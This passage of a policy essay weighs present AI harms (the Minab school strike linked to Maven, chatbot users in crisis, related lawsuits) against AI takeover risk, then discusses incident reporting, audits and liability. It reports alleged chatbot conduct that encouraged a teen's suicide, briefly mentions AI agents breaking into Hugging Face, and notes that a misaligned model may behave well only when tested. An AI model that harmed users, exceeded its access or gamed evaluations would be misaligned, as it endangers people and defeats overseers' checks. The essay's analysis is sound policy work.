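The military mistook the site for a Revolutionary Guard naval base because of failures that went back years, according to KEYT's account of the investigation. In The Decoder's account, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst had noticed changes at a site in Minab long before the war, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share data.

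Some people may also have been warned directly. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the mistake was largely a human failure to act on the software's warnings.

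The third reported cause is over-reliance on AI. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the finding, because the unreleased review the article describes lists reliance on Maven alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Some early reporting supports the company. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have checked the target again a day or two before the strike, but would have had little reason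 to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This report and the earlier account could both be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years before. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, a person with very little time to review a recommendation may do little more than approve it.

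Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, but its role in the strike is even less clear. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its investigators' findings. The investigators submitted them in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not published them by November 26. Without the findings, outsiders can't establish whether Maven selected the school or whether the alerts reached the person who approved the strike.

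### What AI may have added

Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) cites two U.S. strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a criticism that would apply even if Maven had played no part.

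AI most plausibly contributes to such errors by increasing the number of strikes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 1% of the entries on a target list are out of date, a campaign that strikes 100 targets from the list in a day will hit one wrong site on average, and a campaign that strikes 1,000 will hit ten. The error rate may also rise if reviewers have less time for each target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to check that targets are legitimate.

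Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### Chatbot users in crisis

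The school strike killed many people at once, whereas any harm from chatbots is spread over a very large number of private conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that is 490,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week.

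A small error in the measured rate also becomes a large number of people. If the true rate were 0.05% instead of 0.07%, the estimate would be too high by 140,000 people. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may be in crisis for many weeks.

The figure also includes people who would have been ill anyway, and the *International AI Safety Report* found no clear evidence of how many of them chatbots had made worse. If 0.06% of users would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT (an invented figure), ChatGPT might account for the remaining 0.01%, or 70,000 people. If 0.08% would have shown them, ChatGPT might be helping more people than it harms. Researchers could learn more by giving randomly chosen users a safer version and comparing how they and other users fare.

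### The lawsuits

Courts, by contrast, consider whether a company is responsible for what happened to one person. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

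The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California that month concerned four suicides and three other mental health crises.

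The lawsuits can't show how common such harm is, because they start from the worst cases. A chatbot's average effect on users also doesn't determine whether the lawsuits have merit. If a chatbot prevented 300 suicides in a year and contributed to 100, it would have done more good than harm, but the 100 families could still have a valid complaint, especially if an easily added safeguard would have saved their relatives.

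| Harm | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Minab strike | People, who kept command of the weapons | More than 150 die and at least 95 suffer injuries | Not the deaths, though the military can correct its target lists | Minutes, after years of errors | No |
| Chatbot users in crisis | Nobody new | Some may get worse or die | Often, with treatment; never after a death | Often weeks to months | No |

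### The case for putting present harms first

Someone can believe an AI takeover is a real danger and still think harms like these come first. The victims are identifiable, and they or their families have claims against particular companies and governments. The evidence already exists in chat logs and targeting records, even if outsiders can't see all of it.

People can also test remedies. OpenAI reported that one version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of difficult test conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and that an update raised this to 92%. OpenAI set the standard and ran the test itself, and better answers don't prove that users recovered. But nobody can run even this kind of before-and-after comparison to measure how many takeovers a policy prevents.

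The most important part of the case is that a company owes a remedy to the people its product injures, whether the chance of an AI takeover is 0.1% or 50%. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist has to stop and help, even if he was on his way to make a donation that would save ten lives.

The reply is that severity and irreversibility can outweigh certainty. If a takeover would kill about four billion people, as Greenblatt's estimates imply, lowering its probability by one in 40 million would save 100 lives in expectation, the same as a programme certain to save 100 people. The people who would die in a takeover are also as real as the children in Minab, even though nobody can yet say which of them a policy would save.

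Every death is irreversible, but a takeover differs from these harms in that nobody would be able to correct the mistake afterwards. The U.S. military can still update its target lists before the next war, and OpenAI can still change ChatGPT next week, although the earlier strikes in Afghanistan suggest that they may not do so.

This is a good reason to spend heavily on preventing takeover, but nobody has measured how much such spending lowers the risk. A funder who relies on the comparison with 100 lives is giving up a countable number of lives to save a number that can only be estimated. That may be the right choice, but it requires more trust in the estimate than people who make this argument usually admit.

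The two sides are also partly talking about different people's obligations. OpenAI can't meet its duty to its users by funding research on takeover, and the Pentagon can't make up for Minab by securing its data centres. The argument from duty therefore gives companies and armies a strong reason to deal first with the harms they cause. It applies much less to a donor who has harmed nobody and is freer to compare how much good each dollar would do. Governments are in both positions, since they cause some harms and have to protect the public from others.

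### Proposals to serve both aims

If one policy reduced both kinds of harm, people could support it without agreeing on which harm matters more. Baum proposed a reconciliation of this kind in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), six years before his paper on language models. He called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thought they were having the wrong dispute. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society.

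Baum suggested three ways to work on both kinds of harm at once: changing AI researchers' norms so that more of them care about social effects, technical research that would make any AI system more beneficial, and policy that covers all AI. He expected that emphasising near-term AI would often be best, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. That advice is less obviously right after September 2026, when a warning about extinction reached more people than most reports on present harms do.

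Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, also called the divide a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). One reason to agree is that a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software will already have staff, legal powers and experience when more dangerous systems arrive. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *Time* in 2023 that taking doomsday risks seriously doesn't mean people should stop talking about present harms.

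Other groups care more about which harms are addressed first. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, concentrates on systems already in use, and the 2025 Brookings article argued that researchers should deal with urgent harms first. They could also support a shared policy, but probably only if it helped existing victims. The most promising candidates are incident reporting, independent audits and liability, though each works better for some harms than for others.

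### Incident reporting

Public databases already list the Minab strike. The AI Incident Database records it as incident 1492 and marks the involvement of Maven and Claude as alleged. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), a similar entry with an AI-generated summary, states more confidently that Maven's recommendations led to civilian deaths. These entries help people find cases, but the volunteers and software that produce them can't discover facts the Pentagon keeps secret.

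A duty to report would produce better evidence if the people involved kept records. In a separate investigation of U.S. strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024, Airwars reported that the military said it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. A reporting law would do little there unless it also required the military to log what its software recommended and what people changed.

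For chatbots, the main benefit would be to reveal patterns. One hospital might see two patients whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged and think little of it, while a national register might show 400 cases involving the same version of the same chatbot. The rules would have to count related cases together, because a single-incident threshold like the one in California's SB 53 would miss them.

Reports can help prevent a takeover only if they cover near misses, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because a report filed after a takeover would come too late. A capable system that hid its behaviour might never be reported.

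### Independent audits

Auditors could pose as users in crisis and measure how often a chatbot encourages a delusion or fails to suggest help. With enough tests, they can find even rare failures. If a chatbot fails in one conversation out of 1,000, auditors who run 3,000 independent tests have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>).

The same method could apply to targeting. An auditor with security clearance could draw 300 entries from a target list and check when someone last verified each one against a recent image. The audit would need no theory about what AI systems want, and it might have found the school before the war.

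Audits are less reliable for detecting takeover risk because a misaligned model may deliberately behave well when it recognises a test. Even 3,000 good answers might not show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Auditors would need to examine how developers trained the model and monitor its work inside the company, which requires very different access from what a customer has.

### Liability

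Lawsuits can compensate families, make unsafe products expensive, and force companies to disclose documents. They work best when someone can identify the victim, the product and the company, as in the chatbot cases. Even in those cases, the plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

The families in Minab are in a much weaker position. U.S. law bars most damages claims against the government for injuries in foreign countries or from combat, and courts have extended some of that protection to military contractors. EconoTimes reported that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that would be a matter for criminal law. For these families, an independent investigation and voluntary compensation may be more realistic than a lawsuit against Palantir.

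Liability also deters companies less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $10 billion, since bankruptcy caps its loss at $1 trillion. In a takeover that ended human government, no court would exist to order payment.

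Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could award extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes. If an escaped AI agent did $5 million of damage, its developer might have to pay far more because the same failure could have been much worse. That would give companies a reason to prevent such failures, but courts would have to make uncertain estimates of how close each accident came to catastrophe.

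### Where the two aims conflict

A policy that covers both chatbot harms and AI takeover still needs staff for each. For example, an agency might need two people for a month to test a chatbot's crisis responses, and six people for two months to test an advanced model for sabotage. Each sabotage test would then take as much staff time as six chatbot tests. The agency also couldn't move people between the two, because a psychiatrist who can recognise mania in a transcript may know nothing about hidden code in a training system. If a law assigns both jobs to one office without funding both kinds of expert, the office has to decide which harm to address first.

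Many useful measures reduce either current harms or the risk of a takeover, but not both. Age checks, crisis lines and up-to-date target lists would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover, while protecting a model's weights from theft and monitoring agents inside AI companies would hardly help someone whose chatbot reinforces his belief that the neighbours are spying on him. People who support only measures that address both problems would leave out much of what either one requires.

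The hardest conflicts arise when the remedy for a present harm increases the danger of losing control. Albergotti points out that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, because it can compare satellite images and search public information on a scale that people can't. According to Reuters, even Iranian business listings included the school. The Decoder reported that the military is supposed to use more AI to close the gaps in its targeting systems. That could save civilians, but it would also connect AI to more of the military's data and make commanders more dependent on AI, as in the gradual route to takeover.

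The military could reduce this conflict by giving an AI system the power to flag a possible school and suspend a strike until a person has checked the target, but no power to add targets or launch weapons. If the system failed, the usual result would be a delay. But a false alarm could leave troops exposed to an attack, so commanders would want a way to override the suspension. In Minab, people reportedly ignored the warnings they already had. Requiring a second officer to approve each override and record the reason would protect civilians better than a warning that anyone can quickly dismiss.
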